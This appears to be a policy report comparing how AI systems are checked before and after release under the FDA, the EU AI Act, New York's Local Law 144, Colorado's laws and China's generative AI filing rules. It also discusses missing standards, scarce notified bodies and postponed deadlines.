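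The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for changes that a manufacturer specifies in advance. A law of December 2022 lets the agency approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying again for each one. The FDA's guidance for AI software dates from December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

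- a description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the manufacturer to verify each one
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate its performance and introduce the update
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications, both individually and together

For the tumour software, the description might cover retraining twice a year on scans from new types of scanner. The protocol would set out where the scans come from, how the team keeps test scans separate from training scans, and what share of tumours the new version must find in each age group. Only a version that passes can go to hospitals under the plan. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which may require a new application. The device must also keep its intended use, so the manufacturer could not use a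 plan to turn the software into a general tool for diagnosing chest disease.

The FDA authorised plans before the 2022 law. In February 2020, for example, it authorised one along with software that guides users through heart ultrasound scans.

The AI Act has a similar but much less detailed requirement. Annex IV requires a detailed description of the changes the provider has determined in advance and of the technical solutions that will keep the system compliant. The larger difference is that an FDA reviewer examines the plan before authorising the device, while in the EU a notified body can examine it only if one is involved. The provider of a CV-screening tool writes and approves its own plan. A permissive plan would let that provider avoid later reassessments, and CERRE notes that providers have a strategic choice about how broad to make the first assessment.

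An approved plan also reverses the usual order of design and verification, because the reviewer judges the rules for choosing data and the pass marks before the team selects any scans. The manufacturer still applies the rules and runs the tests on its own, so the reviewer has checked the manufacturer's decision process but not the retrained model.

### When a changed system is still the same system

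Some changes are hard to classify because they mix several kinds of modification. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes software that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease that mainly affects older people, the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce differences between age groups, and a feature that explains what would have changed a patient's result. Hospital engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight.

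Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same. Many clinicians disagree, partly because they can no longer use the explanations when talking to families. Twelve hospitals or other institutions hold licences for the software.

Ferrario's answer comes from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same between two dates if three things remain the same:

1. its function, meaning what its designers built it to do
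2. its trustworthiness profile, which is the set of requirements it must meet to work properly, for example on accuracy, fairness and explanation
3. its trustworthiness level, a combined measure of how well it meets them

In the example, the function is unchanged, but the fairness constraints and explanations alter the profile. The retraining probably also reflects a fall in the level. The hospital now has a different system unless the provider planned for these changes.

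The combined level moves in steps, so fluctuations within a step do not matter. A fall from "high" to "medium", however, should lead the provider to consider a reassessment. Ferrario argues that reacting to every requirement separately would cause too many alarms, and compares the combined level to the star ratings that summarise a car's crash tests.

This measure would make cumulative drift easier to detect, because an auditor could compare each version's level with the original's. But it fits the AI Act badly in one respect, because a high-risk system must meet every requirement, and in a combined level better robustness could mask worse accuracy for older patients. Ferrario accepts that the weights depend on the context and the designer, and asks providers to declare and justify them, but a provider could still choose weights that made reassessment unlikely. Setting a separate minimum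 for each requirement, alongside the combined level, would reduce this danger.

Ferrario also asks when two copies in use at the same time count as the same system, and finds no criterion in the Act for systems outside product law. If twelve licensees use copies of a system and the explanations fail in one hospital, someone has to decide whether the other eleven need the same correction. The Act's rule on modifications only compares a system with its own earlier state, so it does not help when the twelve copies have each changed in different ways. Ferrario would treat two copies as the same only if their function, profile and current level match.

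The paper offers a way of thinking about these questions, and Ferrario says plainly that it is not a validated compliance procedure.

### A claim that expires

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, proposes a more radical change. Instead of a certificate that a system complies, the company that deploys it would file a claim about how often it fails, with a confidence level and an end date. For the tumour software, the claim might look like this, with invented figures:

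| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Frozen configuration | Version 4.2, with all its settings |
| Declared mix of cases | 90% routine scans, 10% difficult ones |
| Failure limit (τ) | 5% |
| Accepted risk of a false certification (α) | 2.5% |
| Accepted risk of a false alarm in monitoring (β) | 5% |
| Expiry (H) | After 50,000 scans |
| Fallback | Radiologists read scans without the software |

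The company withdraws the software if monitoring raises an alarm, if the configuration no longer matches, or when the claim expires.

The overall failure rate depends on the mix of cases. If the software fails on 2% of routine scans and 12% of difficult ones, its failure rate under the declared mix is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. But if 40% of the hospital's scans are difficult, the actual rate is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%, which is over the limit. The company therefore has a motive to declare an easy mix. deVadoss proposes comparing the declared mix with the cases that actually arrive and charging a penalty for the difference. In a simulation, a high enough penalty nearly eliminated false certifications based on a favourable mix, though no finite penalty guarantees complete honesty.

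To certify the claim, an auditor examines n cases, counts k failures and calculates an upper bound on the true failure rate:

U = Beta⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, n − k)

Beta⁻¹ is a standard statistical function that most spreadsheets can compute. With no failures, the formula becomes 1 − α^(1/n), the same bound as for a clean test result. The claim passes if U is no higher than the limit. With 400 cases, a limit of 5% and α at 2.5%, the auditor can accept at most 11 failures, an observed rate of 2.75%. The gap between that rate and the 5% limit allows for sampling error.

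The error budget deals with repeated certification. The more versions a provider releases, the more likely it is that an unacceptable one will pass by luck. If u unacceptable versions each have a probability α of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − α)^u. For 24 such versions and an α of 2.5%, this is about 46%.

A regulator could therefore fix a total risk and make the provider divide it among versions. deVadoss simulated 24 rounds of certification in which 70% of versions were acceptable and the rest failed at exactly the limit, with a budget of 5%:

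| Rule | Acceptable versions certified | Sequences with at least one false certification |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the permitted risk each round | 21% | 1% |
| Use the same 5% each round | 94% | 23% |
| Increase the budget after a pass and reduce it after a failure | 92% | 34% |

Halving gives the strongest protection, but after about 15 rounds hardly any version passes, however good it is. deVadoss presents the third rule as a way to keep certifying good versions while limiting, roughly, the share of certified versions that are unacceptable. In this simulation, however, the simple second rule did better on that share (1.6% against 2.7%) and on both measures in the table. The third rule's advantage is a guarantee that would still hold if far more of the versions were bad.

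The scheme needs a lot of evidence. If a failure means a missed tumour and one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, an auditor needs about 40,000 ordinary scans to obtain 400 relevant cases. Checking small groups is harder still. In one of deVadoss's examples, the failure rate is 15%, three times the limit, for a group that makes up 1% of cases, and 2% for everyone else. The system still passes a 400-case audit 85% of the time. Checking that group reliably takes 312 of its cases, so an auditor sampling at random would need 31,200 cases in all. An auditor who could identify the group in advance could collect the 312 directly, at far lower cost.

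Monitoring is slow to detect moderate declines in performance. When the simulated failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, after 55 cases on average. When the rate rose to 8%, the monitor raised an alarm within the next 1,000 cases in only 45% of runs.

Withdrawing a system also has a drawback, because somebody else must do the work. If radiologists take over, for example, they may be so busy that other patients wait longer. This added harm can be measured per case, with one failure counting as 1. Withdrawal then does more harm than good if the added harm exceeds the difference between the system's failure rate and the radiologists'. With rates of 20% for the system and 1% for radiologists, the threshold is 0.19 per case. At these rates, a regulator that counted only incidents would always favour withdrawal, however long other patients waited.

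deVadoss tested the proposal only on simulated data and acknowledges that the audits need independent people to judge the outcomes. There is also a conflict with CERRE's approach. Any change to the frozen configuration would count as a substantial modification, so a repair that stopped the software crashing would end the claim just as a new base model would. A provider might then put off small repairs.

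Certificates from notified bodies expire under Article 44 of the AI Act, so deVadoss's criticism that the Act's assessment has no expiry is right only about internal control. Under internal control, a declaration of conformity can stand for as long as the provider believes that nothing substantial has changed. Legislators could add an end date to these declarations without adopting the rest of deVadoss's scheme. An end date would at least oblige the provider of a CV-screening tool to look at its training data again.

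## Missing standards, few assessors and postponed dates

A pre-release assessment needs criteria precise enough to apply and, for some systems, a notified body with the authority to apply them. Both have to exist well before the rules take effect. A company that plans to release a CV-screening tool in December 2027 will probably choose the training data early that year, so a data-quality standard published that autumn would come too late to influence the choice. The rules for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few days beforehand. On the original start date, no harmonised standard had legal effect under the AI Act, and notified bodies were scarce or missing.

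### From request to legal effect

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to deliver standards for high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The Commission revised its request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2025, which they missed too.

A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. National standards bodies then comment and vote on each draft in a public enquiry, the committee revises it, and a second, formal vote normally follows before publication. The European Commission reviews the published standard before citing it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Only the citation creates a presumption of conformity. A company may follow an uncited published standard, or an international one such as ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, but it gains no such presumption.

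In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up standards development, partly by letting drafts skip the formal vote, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Without that vote, national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text that the committee changed after the enquiry. The European trade union confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) reports that the Commission also checks drafts before the enquiry. That should make the Commission less likely to refuse to cite a finished standard.

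One standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, has completed the whole process. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The others were still in development in October. The table takes its list of standards from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority. The enquiry dates come from CYS, Cyprus's standards authority, and from the logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

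| Subject | Article of the Act | Standard | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry closed July 2026 |
| Data quality, and bias | 10 | prEN 18284, prEN 18283 | In development |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to enquiry May 2026 |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
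| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Enquiry closed July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

EN 18286 was cited almost a year after its enquiry opened at the end of October 2025. At that pace, the standards on risk management, logging and cybersecurity would gain legal effect in spring 2027. A draft whose enquiry opened in December 2026 would do so in about November 2027, just before the rules for the listed uses begin to apply.

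EN 18286 mainly concerns one article and applies to every sector alike, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that the new standard "changes everything" is an exaggeration. The standard gives companies a framework for organising and documenting development, which is useful for internal audits, but it can't be used to decide whether applications from three large cities are representative enough for a nationwide recruitment tool. Following it also doesn't exempt biometrics providers from using a notified body, because that exemption depends on standards for the system itself (Articles 8 to 15).

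Manufacturers of regulated products may have to wait for a further round of standards. In Recital 21 of the Omnibus, the European Union calls for standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of each product law. These should build on AI standards that the Commission has already cited, and it has cited only one so far.

According to the European Ombudsman, people preparing a report on the drafting process questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on JTC 21, and later complained. In November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to ensure more openness, as the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports. It matters who these experts are and who employs them, because they will in effect help decide how much bias or error a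 provider may accept. But more consultation could slow the remaining drafts. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) describes the Commission's proposals for faster standard-setting and better representation of small companies, but these date only from October 2026 and will probably come too late for most of those drafts.

### How an organisation becomes a notified body

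Before an organisation can act as a notified body, its member state must choose a notifying authority. The organisation applies to that authority, usually with a certificate from the national accreditation body confirming its competence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the application included an accreditation certificate and two months otherwise. The Commission lists approved bodies in NANDO, a public database, and only then can a body start work on its first certificate under the Act.

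Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025, and some were late, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* reports that Germany's implementing law passed the Bundesrat, the upper chamber, only in July 2026. The *Notification* page of the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network agency, sets out Germany's plan to use the authorities that already supervise assessors under product law. The agency itself would fill this role for radio equipment.

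AESIA still counted no notified bodies in December 2025. In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first organisation accredited for biometric AI. Two weeks later, BSI (2026), the British standards and certification group, announced a temporary accreditation from the Dutch accreditation body. Accreditation is an important step, but it does not by itself entitle either organisation to issue certificates under the Act.

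The Omnibus is meant to speed up designation under the AI Act for organisations that already assess products. An organisation can seek designation under both the AI Act and a product law through a single application and procedure, if the product law provides for this. An organisation already designated under several product laws applies only once under the AI Act. Under certain conditions, existing notified bodies for products may also assess the AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026.

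That period ends around 28 January 2028, when existing assessors lose their temporary power. Organisations can still apply after that date, since Recital 18 allows applications "at any time during and after these 18 months". But the rules for AI in products start six months after the period ends, so on the recital's wording, an assessor that had not obtained its designation by January could not assess AI when manufacturers first needed it.

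### The new dates, and an article that did not move

The high-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. The rules for AI in products under Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed that the rules start some months after it confirmed that standards or other support were available, with these two dates as the latest possible. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates instead. Fixed dates make it easier for companies to plan, but the rules will apply even if the standards aren't ready.

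The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them and the duties of providers and deployers. Article 43, on conformity assessment, is in Section 5 and has applied since 2 August 2026. It has little practical effect because it depends on two postponed articles, and nobody has to use its procedure until they apply. Article 6, in Section 1, determines whether a system is high-risk, and Article 16, in Section 3, obliges providers to have their systems assessed.

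The early start lets the Commission cite standards, and apparently lets a provider seek a certificate before it needs one, because Section 5 also contains the rules on standards and certificates. The rules on notified bodies, in Section 4, have applied since August 2025. A company that sells mood-recognition cameras to shops could, if it found a notified body, apply in spring 2027 and avoid a queue in the autumn. But a few months of the certificate's four years would pass before the company needed it.

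### Systems released before the dates

Even after December 2027, many systems will remain outside the rules. Under Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system released before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 177 equates a significant change with a substantial modification.

Systems intended for use by public authorities are an exception. Their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed. (The EU's own large databases for borders, visas and asylum have until the end of that year.) A recruitment tool designed for city councils therefore has a deadline, while one designed for private retailers has none. It is less clear whether the August deadline applies to a general recruitment tool that a few councils also buy.

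Suppose one company releases a CV-screening tool in November 2027 and a competitor releases a similar one in January 2028. The competitor must document its data, test the tool against thresholds and complete an assessment. The first company has none of these duties under the Act and can keep selling the same version for years. According to a recital in the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, releasing one unit before the duties apply is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model if the design stays the same, so a sale to one customer might exempt a whole product.

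This gives companies a reason to release early, and they save the most on biometric systems that would otherwise need a notified body. Companies that rush a release are also likely to cut short the data checks and internal audits that would have found faults cheaply.

The exemption can also discourage repairs. If the first company finds that its tool misjudges applicants with vocational qualifications, retraining the model might count as a significant change and end the tool's exemption from the Act. The company could not rely on the exception for planned changes, because an exempt system has had no initial assessment.

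Authorities may find it hard to show that an exempt system has changed, because the Act did not require its provider to keep technical documentation of the original version. A cautious provider would keep a dated copy to prove that the system has not changed.

Other factors reduce the incentive to release early. Anti-discrimination and data protection law apply whatever the release date, and large employers may refuse to buy a tool without a CE mark. Few companies can leave an AI product unchanged for long, and a company that replaces the base model to keep up with competitors would probably lose the exemption. Simple scoring models that nobody updates are the most likely to stay exempt, but they are also the most likely to become outdated as applicants or patients change.

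### The queue for medical device certificates

The EU recently required assessments of medical devices and diagnostics before there were enough assessors. The Medical Devices Regulation and its companion for in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests, took effect in stages from May 2017. Existing notified bodies had to seek designation again under stricter criteria. They could apply from November 2017, but the first designation for medical devices came only in January 2019.

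The number of assessors recovered slowly. A new designation in Hungary brought the number of EU notified bodies for medical devices to 50, compared with 55 under the old rules in May 2017 (Citeline, *Hungary’s New Designation Pushes EU Medical Device Notified Body Count To 50*). By early 2026, the Austrian public health institute GÖG was surveying 53 bodies designated under one or both regulations (GÖG, 2026).

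The diagnostics regulation is the closer parallel to the AI Act because it required outside assessment for many products that had not needed it before. The Commission estimates that about 8% of diagnostics needed a notified body under the old rules and about 80% under the new ones. *Medical Device Survey 2024* (2025), by Team-NB, the European association of medical notified bodies, shows how the queue developed. The last column is calculated from the survey's totals.

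| Year | Designated bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 230 | 9 | 4% |
| 2021 | 6 | 604 | 110 | 18% |
| 2022 | 7 | 995 | 341 | 34% |
| 2023 | 12 | 1,565 | 754 | 48% |
| 2024 | 13 | 2,249 | 1,609 | 72% |

The regulation began to apply in May 2022, and at the end of that year about 650 applications had not led to a certificate. That number grew to 811 in 2023, then fell to 640 in 2024, when the bodies issued more certificates than in all the previous years together. These figures only approximate the queue, because some manufacturers will have withdrawn or failed. The 2024 figure is also somewhat too low, because Team-NB's data covered all certificates but only 94% of applications.

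For other medical devices, the Commission reported that by October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. Getting a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. Thousands of certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and hospitals risked losing devices they depended on. In March 2023 the EU therefore extended the transition to the end of 2027 for higher-risk devices and the end of 2028 for the others. It also extended the transition for diagnostics twice, most recently to dates between the end of 2027 and the end of 2029.

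Manufacturers got the extra time under the 2023 extension only if they applied to a notified body by May 2024 and signed an agreement with it by September 2024. The AI Act's postponement has no such condition, so a provider can wait until the autumn of 2027 and then join the queue for assessment.

The comparison with medical devices exaggerates the danger in one respect, because few listed AI systems will need a notified body, and many of the products that do need one already go to an assessor. But a postponement removes less protection when an older check remains in place. Most of the medical devices in the queue had certificates under the earlier rules, while the AI in a recruitment tool or a shop's mood-recognition camera has had no comparable assessment.

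### What the medical assessors expect

In October 2025, Team-NB said that a shortage of assessors could "massively hinder" the AI Act, according to Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*. In a later statement on the Omnibus, before its adoption, Team-NB argued that an extra year for medical devices did not make up for almost two years in which governments had done little to enable designation. It expected designation procedures to begin in early 2027 at the earliest, once the EU and the member states had adopted the necessary implementing rules. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess the devices. Late standards would make each assessment more complicated.

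A rough calculation supports the concern. If the designation process began in February 2027 and first took 14 months, as it did for medical devices, the first body would be ready in April 2028. If each assessment then took 6 to 12 months, as AESIA estimates for medical devices, the first certificates would appear between October 2028 and April 2029, after the rules had started to apply. Designation under the AI Act could be faster because the objection period is short and many applicants already hold a medical designation. The Omnibus's single application may also help. Team-NB's members would benefit from easy designation and a long transition, but their account of the medical device rules agrees with the official figures.

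### Was the delay justified?

The Commission argued when it proposed the Omnibus that companies could not reasonably prepare without standards, guidance and functioning national authorities. The legislators repeat this argument in Recital 2 of the adopted text, where they say that the delays made compliance more burdensome than expected. They add that the changes should not reduce protection. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, had asked for a two-year pause.

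In November 2025, shortly before the Commission published its proposals, more than 120 civil society organisations and trade unions described the wider package of digital reforms as the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in the EU's history. Their letter covered data protection as well as AI. The objection to the postponement is that people will face unassessed systems in recruitment, credit and policing for another 16 months, and possibly for much longer under Article 111. The delay also favours companies that did not prepare over those that did. Some of the experts who write the standards work for companies that benefit when the standards are late, although nobody has shown that they slowed the work on purpose.

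Some delay was hard to avoid for systems that need a notified body. Without such a body, a manufacturer could not have legally sold even a good product unless it had a temporary exemption or was allowed to assess the product itself.

The case for postponement is weaker for systems under internal control. A shortage of assessors does not affect them, and standards are voluntary, so a provider could have assessed itself against the wording of the Act. The results would have been uneven, and small companies would have had to pay for more legal advice. But the legislators could have postponed the requirements that depend most on standards, such as those on accuracy and data quality, and kept the duty to draw up technical documentation. Makers of CV-screening tools would then already have to record where their training data came from, and an assessor in 2028 would not have to rely on the developers'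 memory.

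## Audits tied to first use, to the calendar or to the whole company

The EU ties its assessment to release, so one assessment covers every customer until the system changes substantially. Other rules tie the check to the day an employer starts using a tool, to a yearly deadline, or to the developer as a whole. More evidence is available on New York City's law on hiring tools than on any of the others. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, more than four years before the AI Act's rules for recruitment tools start to apply.

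### New York City: before first use, then every year

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) bars employers and employment agencies from using an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The duty falls on them even though most lease their tools from a vendor. The employer or vendor chooses the auditor, who must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool and may not work for either of them or have a financial interest in either.

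Most of the required work is arithmetic. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates what share of each group moves forward and compares it with the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The auditor compares selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the city's example, the tool selects 215 of 412 white men (52.2%) and 75 of 164 Black women (45.7%), which gives Black women a ratio of 0.876. Native American women have the lowest ratio, 0.789, because the tool selects 7 of 17. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. Because ratios for small groups are unstable, the auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these 17 women do. The published summary must still give the group's number and selection rate, so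 a reader could work out the ratio.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the highest scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00, even if the 50 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 50 people.

The audit does not have to measure accuracy, so a tool that ranked applicants at random would do very well on it. It also does not have to cover age, disability or education. A New York audit of the CV-screening tool trained on applications from three large cities would reveal its problem with vocational qualifications only if this lowered the results of a whole sex or ethnic group.

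Auditors can use historical data, which are records of the tool's results for real candidates, and vendors may pool these records from several employers. An audit based on pooled records can therefore come before one employer's first use, as required, but after other employers have already used the tool to reject people. If historical data are lacking, the auditor can use test data.

Pooling data can also conceal bias, as *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out, and the city's example appears to merge data from different positions and employers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The tool selects 40 men and 20 women for the first job, and 20 men and 40 women for the second. For each job, the sex selected less often has an impact ratio of 0.5, but in the pooled data both sexes have a selection rate of 30% and the ratio is 1.00.

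*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The law sets no passing score, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool with an impact ratio of 0.5, although a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign under federal discrimination law (the "four-fifths rule"). Employers can be fined for using a tool without a valid audit or without the required publication and notices. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

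### When employers decide whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow definition, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. One employer may therefore need an audit for a tool that another can use without one. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can stay outside the law by making sure that human managers play the predominant role.

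In late 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University looked for audit reports and notices on employers' websites, as a job seeker might. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports the results:

| Employers | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice to candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
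| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. An employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

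Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a clear motive to withhold a poor result, because the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a far more expensive discrimination case.

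The study covers employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer popular internships, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

The New York State Comptroller later reviewed the responsible city department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of these never reached the department.

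Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and publication. (Their firm sells bias audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.) All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit. The review therefore found problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, and it could not count those that had wrongly decided the law did not cover them.

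The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it relied mainly on complaints, and rejected applicants can't complain about a tool if they never learn it was used. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, although it may review some of the cases the Comptroller identified.

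Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis.

The New York evidence is a good reason not to let companies decide privately that an audit law does not cover them. The main problem with letting them do so is that nobody can tell from the evidence how many employers decided wrongly. The city could have required employers to register every hiring tool, including those they consider exempt. The AI Act has a similar requirement for providers that claim the exemption in Article 6(3). But a provider that concludes its system is not on the list of sensitive uses does not have to register it, so the EU could face the same problem on a smaller scale.

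### Colorado: from yearly assessments to notices

Colorado's legislators first chose assessment by the deployer. Their 2024 act would have required a deployer of a high-risk system, or a third party it hired, to complete an impact assessment at least once a year, according to Health Law Advisor. HR Dive reported that the deployer would also have needed to complete one within 90 days of a modification and publish a statement about the systems it used. The act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), made an exception for changes to systems that continue to learn, if the changes had been determined in advance in the first assessment and included in the technical documentation. The AI Act has nearly the same exception.

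A Colorado employer, like a city council assessing a recruitment tool under the AI Act, would have known its own applicants but depended on the developer for information about the system. The employer could have used a modified system for up to three months before assessing it.

Colorado's 2024 act was due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, so the 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026), and this approach was never tested in practice.

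The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies from 1 January 2027 and consists mainly of duties to inform people. Developers must tell deployers about a tool's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of its training data. Deployers must tell people before using a tool to influence an important decision, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's role. The person can then ask for a review by someone with the training and authority to overrule the decision, as far as this is "commercially reasonable".

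According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the state attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must normally allow 60 days to correct a violation before going to court. The law gives individuals no new right to sue.

A rejected applicant in Denver could therefore have their application reviewed again, but a single review would be unlikely to reveal that the tool ranks all applicants with vocational qualifications erratically. The developer would learn of the pattern only if employers noticed it across many reviews and reported it.

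Colorado's new law covers more employers than New York's. It applies when a tool's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. Unlike New York's law, it therefore covers an employer that gives a tool's ranking the same weight as a manager's opinion. California's new rules, which start on the same day as Colorado's, are narrower because they apply only when a business makes a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

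As of early December 2026, Colorado's start date had not changed, but Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI might delay it. The attorney general held a hearing on draft rules in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Crenshaw asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt.

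### China: a filing with the state before public release

China, like the EU, requires checks on some AI before release, but the state takes part directly. Its interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services that produce text, images or other content for the public. If such a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor.

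The criteria are unusually exact. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, published a technical document with numerical pass marks, which later became the basis of a national standard:

| What the provider checks | Pass mark in the 2024 document |
|---|---|
| A data source, before collecting from it | No more than 5% illegal or harmful content |
| At least 4,000 items of training data, by hand | At least 96% acceptable |
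| Answers to at least 1,000 test questions, by hand | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the service should answer | It refuses no more than 5% |

The first two checks concern the choice of training data, and the first takes place before the provider collects the data. Neither the AI Act nor the New York law sets comparable numbers. But the provider applies these early criteria itself, and the authorities normally become involved only when it files the service.

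Officials then test the service too. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials asked companies' models batches of questions, many on politically sensitive subjects. An employee of one company told the newspaper that its model failed the first time without a clear reason, that colleagues had to ask other companies what might be wrong, and that the process took months. An EU notified body must explain a refusal in detail.

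The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024. It publishes lists of these services but not the assessments. A company whose filing fails cannot legally offer the service to the public.

This assessment covers different things from the EU's. The document lists discrimination and violations of people's rights among its risks, but also content that conflicts with "core socialist values", so a service can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. A conventional model that scores job applicants would not need this assessment, because it generates no content for the public. The measures also exclude generative AI that a company develops and uses without offering it to the public.

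### Outside evaluation of the most capable models in the EU

General-purpose models have their own rules in the AI Act, separate from those on high-risk systems. The Act classes the most capable ones as models with systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. The Commission presumes that a model belongs in this class if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can know about a model well before release.

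In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that developers may sign to show how they comply. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer assesses the risks before release and has independent external evaluators test the model. The developer may omit the external evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early enough and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must take the added uncertainty into account.

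The code also calls for lighter evaluations at points the developer sets in advance, for example when training has used a certain amount of computing power. These come earlier than the outside evaluation, but the developer can do them alone.

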